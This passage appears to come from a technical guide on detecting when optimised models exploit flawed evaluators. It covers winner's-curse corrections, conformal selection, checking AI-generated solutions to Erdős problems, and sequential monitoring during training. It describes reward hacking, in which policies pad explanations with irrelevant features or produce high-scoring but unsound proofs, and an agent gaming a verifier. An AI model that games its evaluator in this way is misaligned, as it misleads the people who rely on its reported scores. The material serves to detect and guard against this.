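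Neither the number of trained parameters nor numerical precision explained the difference. In one comparison, a more capable starting model made exploitation worse, raising the loss from 0.017 to 0.087. A developer can therefore use an audit of this kind to identify evaluators to avoid, but not to predict how much quality a run will lose. The evidence comes from a single artificial task and models of about 4 billion parameters.

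The mathematician could insert mistakes into proofs she knows are correct. She would then know which of two proofs is worse without reading a large sample. With one pair for each of 60 theorems, an estimated selection error of 0.21 would have a margin of about 0.10 either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a good evaluator from a coin flip, but not to distinguish a selection error of 0.14 from one of 0.21. The result would also cover only the kinds of mistakes she thought to insert.

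### Do benchmark scores predict results?

Most developers do not run tests like these themselves. They choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, usually the share of pairs in which it prefers the better answer. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

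Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, investigated whether a better benchmark could predict more. They used each of 14 reward models to choose among up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Programs can check the final answers, so no human had to verify them. For each reward model, they plotted one curve for its own scores and another for the actual correctness of the answers it chose, as the number of answers to choose from increased. They measured overoptimisation as the area between the curves divided by the area under the correctness curve.

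They then tried 16 ways of building a benchmark. The table shows how much of the variation in overoptimisation five of them explained, where 1 is all of it. In all but the last row, the reward model has to score the correct answer above every incorrect one.

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Variation explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
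| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The mathematics section of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, uses the first design. Its human-written answers average 219 tokens (words or parts of words), while its model-written step-by-step answers average 407. A reward model can therefore do well by scoring short answers higher, without detecting errors. It has to evaluate the mathematics when the correct and incorrect answers look alike and come from many models.

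A benchmark that predicts overoptimisation in best-of-n well may be worse at predicting results after reinforcement learning. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 for overoptimisation but only 0.74 for results after reinforcement learning, where another design exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law and advise against designing benchmarks only to predict overoptimisation. But with 14 reward models, an r² of 0.74 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.91, so chance could explain the difference.

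Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark to predict how good a model trained with a given reward model will be, because a full training run for every candidate is too expensive. Such benchmarks can help a developer choose between reward models, but they do not show that the chosen reward model is free of rare exploits.

A developer who pays for her own test has to decide how to divide the checks between prompts and answers to each prompt. Wen and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, adding answers to each prompt improves the prediction more than adding prompts does. If the mathematician can give each proof an absolute mark, ten proofs of one theorem provide 45 pairs to compare, while two proofs of each of five theorems provide only five. Certifying an exploit rate instead requires sampling many different theorems.

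### Evidence from earlier runs

A developer may also trust an evaluator because earlier optimisation never exploited it. This is good evidence only if the evaluator influenced those runs. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, examined their own system, in which a language model designs machine-learning programs and explains its choices. A verifier tests each stated reason. If the model claims that a certain input matters, for example, the verifier removes that input and measures how much accuracy falls. The system then searches for designs with a high value of

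accuracy + λ × verifier score

To measure the verifier's influence, the researchers defined a pressure ratio ρ. It is the average of λ × verifier score over the run, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across the designs. In their original system, ρ was between 0.007 and 0.089 on six tasks, so the verifier hardly affected the search. This was partly because another rule reduced λ whenever accuracy was low. The fact that those runs didn't exploit the verifier is therefore not evidence that it was robust.

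Lee and colleagues then raised λ until ρ reached 64. The verifier score is an average over the stated reasons, so an agent can often raise it by leaving out weak ones. The agent did not learn to do this at any level of pressure. When the researchers explained the scoring rule and told it to give fewer reasons, it gave 18–35% fewer on four of the six tasks. During the search, however, it made at most 38 proposals and received no feedback about how many reasons it had given. The researchers attribute the null result largely to these conditions and do not claim that the verifier is robust.

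A high ρ is also weak evidence of pressure. If the verifier gave every design the same score, a large λ would make ρ large without changing which design won. The researchers therefore also counted how often the verifier changed the final choice. It did so in 33% of runs even at the lowest nonzero λ tested, and in more than 70% at the two highest settings.

The agent's access to the verifier also matters. In a separate test, the agent could try removing inputs before it submitted its explanation. On four of the six tasks, it then gave fewer reasons and a larger share of them passed, although most of these changes were no bigger than the variation between identical runs. On one of the four, the explanations' score on data the agent had not seen fell from 0.034 to 0.016, which may be partly due to a rule that limits the scores of small designs.

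## How should the winning candidates be confirmed?

A search often ends with a few outputs that someone intends to use, such as one proof for each theorem or a dozen molecules for a laboratory to make. A mathematician can read each proof before anyone relies on it, so she doesn't need to know how often the optimiser produces exploits in general. But the highest-scoring candidate may be bad, so she has to plan to read several.

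### Why the winner disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option usually turns out worse than its estimate, because this rule favours overestimated options. Suppose three proofs all deserve 4 marks, and the marking model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one mark. The highest of the three marks then averages 4.85. With 30 proofs it averages about 6, because the expected overestimate grows to about two standard deviations, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains.

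The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing was one standard deviation of the error, the best option won 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate was too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. At three standard deviations, the best option won 98% of the time and the average excess was 0.07. These figures come from their 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which made the excess seem to shrink much faster with spacing than it does.

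The usual remedy is to move each mark towards the average before comparing them:

corrected mark = average + w × (mark − average)

w = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of marking errors)

A developer can estimate both variances from a set of checked proofs. If the errors are the same size for every proof, the correction makes the winner's expected value more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some marks are less reliable than others, it can change the ranking. Suppose the average is 3 and true quality has a standard deviation of 1. A short proof gets 5 marks, with a typical error of half a mark, and a long one gets 6, with a typical error of two marks. Then w is 0.8 for the short proof and 0.2 for the long one, so the corrected marks are 4.6 and 3.6, and the short proof wins.

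The correction's accuracy depends on how well the assumed distribution of true quality matches the real one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) warns that such methods are sensitive to this assumption, arguably most when cases are selected by their results. It proposes a version that adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment and reports less bias than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta.

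No version helps much against exploits that were absent from the checked proofs. In the earlier example with rare exploits, shrinkage based on ordinary noise would predict that the winner of a 60,000-proof search is 2.14 standard deviations better than average, but the true figure was −0.18. Somebody has to read the winning proof to find out whether it is an exploit.

### A shortlist and fresh checks

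In two-stage selection, the evaluator picks a shortlist and fresh checks decide which candidates to use. Reddy M and Karmakar did this for short programs, where checks are easy to run. In each round, a learned verifier chose 32 of 512 programs, and they ran all 32 to see which worked.

If a fraction s of the shortlist is sound, the chance that k readings include at least one sound proof is

1 − (1 − s)^k

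If s = 10%, she needs k = 29 readings to reach 95%. She needs 5 if s = 50% and 299 if s = 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for the rule of three, but now she hopes to find the rare kind of proof.

Twenty-nine readings is the budget, but she will usually need fewer. If she reads one proof at a time and stops at the first sound one, she reads about ten on average. For ten theorems, she needs a budget of 51 readings per theorem to have a 95% chance of confirming a proof of every one, but she still reads only about 100 proofs in total on average.

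These figures assume that a tenth of the shortlist is sound for each theorem. An average of 10% over many theorems could instead mean that every shortlisted proof is sound for one theorem in ten and none is sound for the rest. In that case, reading 29 proofs of a single theorem has only a 10% chance of turning up a sound one, and she would do better to read one or two and move on to another theorem.

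A wider search can also fill the shortlist with exploits. Suppose, as before, that one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit that outranks everything else, and that a tenth of the other leading candidates are sound. She reads down from the top of the ranking.

| Candidates searched | Expected number of exploits at the top | Readings for a 95% chance of a sound proof | Chance of success with 29 readings |
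|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 29 | 95% |
| 1 million | 10 | 39 | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 134 | almost 0% |

She needs about one extra reading for each exploit. If she still does only 29 readings when the search grows to 10 million candidates, all of them would be of exploits, and she could wrongly conclude that the search had found no sound proofs.

A second filter can reduce the number of proofs she has to read if its mistakes differ from the evaluator's. If it removed 90% of the exploits and none of the sound proofs, the largest search in the table would need 39 readings instead of 134. She may also be able to skip some proofs herself, since many exploits may share a fault that is easy to recognise after seeing it twice.

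### What more tests revealed about docking

Drug discovery has used two-stage selection for decades. A docking program places a model of each molecule in a protein's binding site and scores how well it fits. Chemists then make some of the high-scoring molecules and test whether they bind. The scoring function is usually based on physics rather than training data, but it has the same role as a learned evaluator, and each laboratory test is a check.

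Liu, Mailhot and colleagues (2024) docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down some antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of the molecules. They report the work in *The impact of Library Size and Scale of Testing on Virtual Screening*. An earlier search of 99 million molecules against the same enzyme had led to only 44 tests. *Virtual screening. Validated*, a commentary on the work, gives the hit rates as 11.4% for the smaller search and 22.4% for the larger one.

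The smaller search produced five hits in 44 tests, so the 95% interval for its hit rate runs from about 4% to 25%. A search with a true hit rate of 22.4% would produce five or fewer hits in 44 tests about 5% of the time. The apparent doubling is therefore uncertain, almost entirely because the smaller search had only 44 tests. The researchers also chose the molecules differently, since the larger set included some picked by hand and others picked by score alone.

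Liu and colleagues measured this uncertainty by drawing smaller random samples from their 1,521 results. The hit rate varied widely in samples of a few dozen and stabilised only in samples of several hundred, as sampling theory predicts. If the true rate is 22.4%, the measured rate will usually fall between about 10% and 35% with 44 tests, and between about 18% and 27% with 400.

The estimate also depends on how far down the ranking the chemists test. According to the commentary, the hit rate was 47.7% when the comparison took only 44 molecules from the larger search, against 22.4% for nearly 1,300 that scored in the top 1%. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* found that among 1,293 high-ranking AmpC molecules, 247 of them inhibitors, the docking score still ranked an inhibitor above a non-inhibitor 76.5% of the time. Two newer neural networks,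 Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3, did so 68.1% and 60.5% of the time. Starting at the top of the docking ranking is therefore the better way to find one working molecule, but estimating the hit rate of the whole shortlist requires sampling from all of it.

A small number of tests can also make a method look useless. In *CACHE Challenge #1*, a team looking for molecules that bind a target protein had a hit rate of about 3.4% with large-scale docking. None of the 24 molecules they chose by another method was a hit. They calculated that if the two methods were equally good, there was about a 45% chance of getting no hits in 24 tests, so they did not conclude that either was better. At a hit rate of 3.4%, it takes 87 tests to have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

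In the AmpC study, searching more molecules seems to have helped, and hit rates rose steadily with the docking score. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a similar pattern for another protein. A search of 2.6 billion molecules found more potent ones than a search of 7 million, although the smaller search had only 34 tests, too few according to the paper.

But Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that larger libraries also contain more exploits, which are rare molecules that rank highly only because of faults in the scoring. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports that such molecules can dominate the leading candidates. The researchers rescored leading AmpC candidates with other physical methods, then tested both the rejected and the accepted molecules. None of the rejected molecules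 measurably inhibited the enzyme, while 57% of the 89 accepted ones did. Testing the rejected molecules let the researchers confirm that the filter was not discarding good candidates.

### Conformal selection

Sometimes there are too many promising outputs to check individually. A developer might have 1,000 new proofs and want to keep as many as possible, while ensuring that no more than about 10% of those kept are unsound. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, describe a way to do this with any evaluator, however inaccurate. For proofs that are either sound or unsound, it works as follows:

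1. Take a random sample of proofs from the same source as the candidates, and have the mathematician label each one sound or unsound.
2. For each candidate, count the unsound proofs in the sample whose marks are at least as high as the candidate's. Add one, and divide by the sample size plus one. The result is the candidate's conformal p-value.
3. Rank the m candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest, and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/m, where q is the share of false winners the developer will tolerate.
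4. Accept the first k candidates.

Steps 3 and 4 are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for limiting false discoveries. Together, the steps set a minimum mark that depends on the checks. Suppose the mathematician has labelled 299 proofs, and q is 10%. Five of the unsound ones have marks of 6.5 or more, and so do 200 of the 1,000 candidates. The lowest-marked of these 200 has a p-value of 6/300, or 0.02. The limit is 0.1 × 200/1,000, also 0.02, so the developer can accept all 200. Lowering the minimum mark to 6 would admit 300 candidates, but 14 unsound proofs in the sample score that high. The p-value would then be 15/300, or 0.05, which exceeds the limit of 0.03.

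The method works because the candidates and the labelled proofs come from the same source. If one candidate is mixed with the 299 labelled proofs, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the candidate. The chance that the candidate is among the six highest-marked unsound proofs in this group is therefore at most 6/300, or 0.02. In general, the chance that a candidate is unsound and still has a p-value of t or less is at most t. Among 1,000 candidates, a cut-off of 0.02 therefore lets through at most 20 unsound ones on average, which is 10% of the 200 accepted. Jin and Candès prove that the limit still holds when the data determine the cut-off.

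The limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so any single selection can have more false winners. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) notes that the p-values depend on each other because they all use the same labelled examples. If the 299 proofs happen to include unusually few high-scoring unsound ones, every candidate looks better than it should. The method can also reject many good candidates. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by scoring candidates differently.

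Conformal selection is poorly suited to confirming a single winner. To accept only the top candidate out of 1,000 with q = 10%, the developer needs a p-value of at most 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value with n labelled proofs is 1/(n + 1), so this takes at least 9,999 labelled proofs, whereas reading the winner takes one check.

### When the candidates have been optimised

The guarantee fails if the labelled proofs come from the base policy and the candidates come from an optimiser that used the same evaluator. Suppose the 1,000 candidates are winners of best-of-60,000 searches and 45% are exploits, as in the earlier example. The candidates' marks are so high that almost certainly none of the 299 labelled proofs matches them. Nearly every candidate has a p-value of 1/300, far below the limit of 0.1 for accepting all 1,000. The developer therefore accepts them all, expecting at most 100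 to be unsound, but about 450 are.

The simplest correction is to label proofs that have gone through the same optimisation. If the mathematician reads 299 other best-of-60,000 winners, about 135 of them will be exploits, and the method will no longer accept all the candidates. If the exploits' marks look just like those of the sound winners, the method will probably accept none.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a correction for selection that reuses existing labels. It compares each selected candidate only with the labelled examples that the same selection rule would have picked. This restores the guarantee but discards most of the labels. If the rule picks the top 1%, only about three of 299 labelled proofs remain, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. A stricter rule leaves even fewer proofs.

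Old labels are even less useful after reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selects by mark alone, so a winning proof marked 6.8 is as likely to be sound as a base proof of the same theorem with the same mark. Reinforcement learning can change that likelihood, because the policy may learn a fault that earns 6.8 marks and produce it increasingly often. The developer then needs checks on the trained model's own outputs, as with a certificate.

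What the labels measure also matters. Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning guided docking screens*, trained a classifier on one million docked molecules and used conformal prediction to pick promising ones from 3.5 billion. Their labels were docking scores, so the statistical guarantee concerns which molecules would dock well, and chemists still have to test in the laboratory which ones bind.

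### Checking solutions to Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved conjectures, which Thomas Bloom has collected in an online database. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI research agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems the database listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia, which contains a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language, returned 212 solutions as potentially correct.

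People then checked the 212 solutions in two stages. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant subjects, first read them quickly, accepting that they might misjudge some, and reduced the list to 27. Specialists then examined those carefully and consulted outside experts when they could not tell whether a result was new. The team reached a definite verdict on 200 solutions and found the other 12 ambiguous.

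Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Only 13 solved the problem Erdős had intended, and nine of these solutions were already in the literature in some form. The remaining four seemed to be new, although two of them solved only part of a problem.

The next table applies the shortlist formula to these shares, assuming that a mathematician reads solutions at random from a long list with the same composition.

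| What counts as a success | Share of the 200 | Readings for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 31.5% | 8 |
| Also solves the intended problem | 6.5% | 45 |
| Also seems to be new | 2% | 149 |

The number of checks and the work in each depend heavily on what the developer wants to confirm. Feng and colleagues spent the most effort checking whether a solution was already known and whether it answered the right question. They at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they searched further, showed the solutions to outside experts and published them. All the reductions came from finding earlier work, not mathematical errors. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives the count from an earlier version of their work, with five new solutions and eight from the literature.

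Mathematicians sometimes disagreed even about whether a solution was correct. Five of them read Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051, which Feng and colleagues consider the most interesting of the results. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because one important step relied on unnamed "standard comparison theorems". They could not settle the disagreement, and the team published a solution from another run.

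The study measures how often the verifier passed bad solutions, but not how often it rejected good ones. The docking researchers graded a sample of the molecules their filter rejected, but nobody did the same with the outputs for the other 488 problems. Even a modest sample would help show whether the verifier was discarding useful work.

### Formal proofs still need a reader

The proof checker Lean makes it much easier to confirm that a proof is valid. A developer can run it on every candidate instead of a shortlist, so even in a search through 60,000 proofs, nobody has to read them to remove the invalid ones. Lean can also detect "sorry", which users write in place of a missing proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and formally verified every solution. Experts still have to study those solutions to understand the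 ideas in them.

This approach is not yet practical in every subject. Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny proportion of research mathematics exists in Lean, which limits the results a formal proof can build on.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved. Another AI system, Aristotle, translated the solutions into Lean. One of the problems, number 397, turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the IMO.

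A valid formal proof may also prove the wrong statement. Aletheia correctly solved the version of problem 75, a question about infinite graphs, in Bloom's database. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had intended a different problem. The database version was an accurate copy of the question in one of his papers, where he had misstated it. Lean would have accepted a proof of the flawed version.

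*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems with formal statements, caught a similar fault in one form of Vaught's conjecture before using it. The conjecture concerns how many different countable structures can satisfy a set of axioms, and this form claims that the number is either countable or as large as the number of real numbers. If the continuum hypothesis holds, there is no size between these two and the claim is trivially true, so the collection rejected this form. It relied mainly on AI agents to write and review its Lean statements, so readers cannot assume that a person has already compared a statement with the original question.

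The mathematician has to read only one formal statement per theorem, however many proofs the search produces. A mistake in that statement affects every candidate, and a wide search is likely to find it if the faulty version is easier to prove. She should therefore read the statement before the search begins, and reread it if the winning proof is surprisingly short.

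## How can exploitation be detected while optimisation is under way?

Someone has to keep checking during training, because an exploit that earlier tests missed can appear and spread while the marking model's scores keep rising.

The basic method is to draw a fresh random sample of the policy's current proofs at intervals. The mathematician marks them without seeing the marking model's marks, and the developer compares her average mark and the model's with those from earlier in the run. If both have risen, training is probably working. If the model's average has risen and hers has fallen, the policy is overoptimised. If both have fallen, the cause is probably something else, such as harder theorems or unstable training.

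The human checker's judgement must stay outside the training loop. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and evaluators that develop together may adapt to each other while performance measured by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

### How many checks at each point

Suppose the mathematician compares each of the policy's proofs with a fixed reference proof of the same theorem. The policy's win rate is the share of comparisons that its proof wins. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ between two points in the run, she needs about

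7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

checks at each point. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power.

| Fall in win rate | Checks needed at each point |
|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 95 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many checks. If she reads only ten proofs at each stage, her chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% between two stages is about 7%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

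Using the same theorems at both points reduces the number needed, because a hard theorem is hard both times. If the correlation between the two results for a theorem is 0.5, about 190 theorems are enough to detect the ten-point fall.

She can cut the number of readings much further by looking for exploits instead of counting wins. Suppose the win rate fell from 60% to 50% because a sixth of the proofs are now exploits, which always lose. If exploits were almost unknown before, finding even one is informative, and 17 readings have a 95% chance of including one. She can recognise an exploit by comparing her mark for each proof with the marking model's. This doesn't work if exploits were already common, or if quality fell a little in every proof.

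Small samples can also miss real damage to graded scores. In the experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, the true score of a policy trained with the evaluator that rewarded sufficiency fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the evaluator scored the policy 0.940. The researchers measured these scores on 96 explanations, but their quick tests during training used eight. Two samples of eight would typically differ by about 0.09 through chance alone, more than the fall itself. Detecting the fall with 80% power would take about 130 explanations in each sample.

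What the checker records also matters. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the same damaged policy on 80 cases from real access rules, it had the highest overall score of any version they compared. It cited nearly every feature, which raised its overall score on these cases. But its precision, the share of cited features that mattered, tied for the lowest. A mathematician who records each kind of fault separately is more likely to notice such a pattern than one who records a single mark.

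True quality often rises before it falls, so the start of the run can be a poor baseline. If the win rate goes from 50% to 60% and back to 50%, the first and last samples look alike. The developer can instead compare each new sample with the best earlier one. But the best earlier result was probably due partly to luck, so comparing against it makes later results look worse than they are.

### The cost of looking repeatedly

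These sample sizes assume a single comparison, planned in advance, but a developer who monitors a run makes many. If nothing has changed and she tests all the results so far at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Testing each batch separately raises it to 40%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) likewise notes that standard tests control false alarms only when the sample size is fixed in advance.

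The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the planned looks. With ten looks, each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 650 checks per look instead of 385. The developer must also fix the number of looks before the run starts, although she may want to look again as soon as something seems wrong.

### A test that allows any number of looks

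Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a method that allows a look after every check. It treats monitoring as a betting game. Suppose the developer will tolerate exploits in at most 5% of proofs. She starts with an imaginary pound, and before the mathematician reads each proof, she bets that it is an exploit. After the reading,

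new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(z − 0.05)]

where z is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses λ, the size of the bet, before each reading. It can be anything from 0 up to 20, so that her wealth never becomes negative.

With λ = 3.16, an exploit multiplies her wealth by 4 and any other proof multiplies it by 0.84. She raises the alarm if her wealth ever reaches £20, which happens, for example, if three of the first nine proofs are exploits.

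If exactly 5% of proofs are exploits, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1. If fewer are, it is below 1. So while the exploit rate stays at or below 5%, her average wealth is at most £1, whenever she stops. Wealth that is never negative and averages at most £1 has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching £20, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 5%, however often she looks.

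If 20% of proofs are exploits from the start, this bet raises the alarm after about 25 readings on average. At a 10% rate, it tends to lose money, so it may never raise the alarm. The best fixed bet for that rate takes roughly 160 readings.

A long clean period can also delay detection. After 100 clean proofs, a developer who always bets with λ = 3.16 has almost none of her wealth left, and many exploits could then appear before it recovered. Timans and colleagues avoid most of this loss by setting each bet from earlier results. They bet nothing while the observed error rate is below the limit, and increase the bet as the rate rises above the limit. They can also base the bets on recent results only, which makes them react faster to a change but also makes them more erratic.

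One test of the method used an image classifier and gradually added images of a kind it had not been trained to recognise. A plain running average of the errors followed the true error rate well but raised too many false alarms. The betting method kept false alarms within the limit but reacted later. Its guarantee covers only false alarms, so the exploit rate may still be above its own limit when no alarm has been raised, especially after only a few checks.

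### Adding automatic labels

A second model can label many more outputs than a person can. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of true labels to correct the second model's errors. Suppose the second model judges 1,500 proofs and accepts 70% of them. On another 100 proofs, which the mathematician has also read, it accepts 70 and she accepts 60. The corrected estimate is 70% minus 10 points, or 60%.

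This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. If the model usually agrees with her, the estimate varies less than one based on her 100 verdicts alone. Zhang and colleagues combine it with limits that remain valid however often she checks the estimate.

In one experiment, a small language model answering multiple-choice questions was monitored with one true label and 15 automatic ones at each step. From step 200, the questions were harder, and the model's average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. With true labels alone, the method raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding automatic labels brought the alarm forward to between steps 450 and 510 on average, depending on the labelling model. Even the best version needed 170 more true labels after the limit was passed. Much of the delay arises because the method tracks the average error since the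 start, so low errors in the first 200 steps partly offset the later ones.

The savings would probably be smaller during reinforcement learning if the second model shared the evaluator's faults. As exploits spread, the second model would accept proofs that the mathematician rejects. The correction would still be right on average, but noisier. Zhang and colleagues weight the automatic labels by how useful they have been. If those labels no longer correlated with the true ones, their weight would fall towards zero and the developer would again rely on the mathematician's labels.

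### Why a fixed set of checks wears out

Suppose a developer saves 100 copies of the policy, called checkpoints, measures each one's success rate with 200 yes/no checks, and keeps the best. That takes 20,000 checks. A mathematician could not read that many proofs, but if the problems have stored answers, a program can test every checkpoint on the same 200 questions.

The winner's measured rate will usually be too high, for the same reason that the highest-scoring proof disappoints. To find out by how much, let an error be a checkpoint's measured rate minus its true rate, with k checkpoints and m checks of each. For any positive number t, the average value of e^(t × error) for one checkpoint is at most e^(t²σ²/2m), where σ = 0.5 is the largest possible standard deviation of a single yes/no check. For the largest of the k errors, the average of the same quantity is at most k times as big. Taking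 logarithms gives

t × expected largest error ≤ log k + t²σ²/(2m)

Dividing by t and choosing the t that gives the tightest limit,

expected overstatement ≤ σ√(2 log k / m)

For k = 100 and m = 200, this is 10.7 percentage points. If all 100 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the actual overstatement is about nine points.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a more general version. They replace log k with the amount of information that the developer's choice contains about the errors. If she chose the checkpoint before seeing any results, that information is zero, and so is the bias. As with proofs, the bias is small if one checkpoint is far better than the rest. Choosing at random from the top ten replaces log 100 with log 10, which lowers the limit to 7.6 points.

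The developer can remove the selection bias by testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh questions. Another 200 checks give an estimate with a margin of error of about seven points. Without a second test, the developer would need about 5,800 checks of every checkpoint to reduce the upper bound on the bias to two points.

Repeated use can do more damage when each result influences what the developer tries next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (kept aside for testing), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be more than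 63% accurate on the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random. Each attribute had matched the holdout labels slightly by chance, and combining 500 of them added these chance matches together.

A developer could do the same by testing many small changes to the training recipe on the same questions and keeping the ones that seem to help.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also propose a way to reuse a holdout set safely. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the holdout set. When she asks how accurate a model is, it does the following:

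1. It measures the model's accuracy on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy. She learns only that the holdout set agrees.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, which stops the developer from learning enough about individual holdout examples to fit her models to them. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout reported accuracies within about four points of the true values.

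The number of questions that Dwork and colleagues' method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number of answers that reveal overfitting can grow only about as fast as the square of that size. To guarantee errors below ten points with 95% confidence on 100 questions, with at most one answer that reveals overfitting, the theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say that these settings are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment worked with far looser ones. Even so, the method suits tasks with many stored answers better than proofs that a mathematician has to read.

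With only a few hundred checks, it is more practical to reveal less about each test result. Suppose the developer tests up to 100 successive versions of the marking model on the same labelled proofs, learns only whether each version passes, and stops at the first failure. As long as every answer is "pass", the answers cannot influence which version she tests next, so the tests are as reliable as 100 tests planned in advance. With about 380 labelled proofs, she has at least a 95% chance of passing no version whose true accuracy is more than ten points below the pass mark. Dwork and colleagues analyse a general form of this method, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes another method that gives only yes/no answers.

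These methods keep a developer from fitting her choices to chance features of the holdout set. They cannot detect a fault that the policy learned after it wrote the labelled proofs, so the mathematician still has to read proofs from the current policy.

### Warning signs that need no checks

Some measurements need no ground truth, so a developer can record them at every step and order extra checks when one looks unusual. The experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues are a good test of several such measurements because a program computed the true score throughout. The true score started at 0.731 in every run. The last two columns compare averages from the first and last 20 steps of training.

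| Evaluator | Its score at the end | True score at the end | Words per explanation | Features cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932 | 0.838 | 65 → 54 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.865 | 70 → 51 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Works from rules with one missing | 0.458 | 0.840 | 66 → 37 | 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Looks only at the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 | 73 → 54 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Rewards completeness | 1.000 | 0.692 | 70 → 60 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
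| Rewards sufficiency | 1.000 | 0.667 | 65 → 57 | 6.0 → 7.5 |

The evaluator's score did not predict the true score. Four runs ended with a perfect evaluator score, but their true scores ranged from 0.667 to 0.865. The run with the lowest evaluator score had one of the highest true scores.

Output length is a common warning sign because many evaluators overrate long answers. Here it did not reveal the exploit, because explanations became shorter in every run, including the two in which the policy learned to pad them with irrelevant features. The number of features cited did reveal the padding. In the runs that rewarded sufficiency, it left the range of all the other runs within the first third of training. But a developer would have to suspect padding before thinking to count them, and the count looked normal in the run where the evaluator considered only the decision. In that run, most training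 steps gave every attempt the same reward, which would have revealed the problem.

A sudden jump in KL divergence is a good reason to read some proofs, although a useful new proof technique can also cause one. A small divergence does not rule out exploitation. In the earlier example, exploits became 1,000 times as common with a divergence of only 0.06 nats, which would be easy to miss in a run where the total divergence is several nats.

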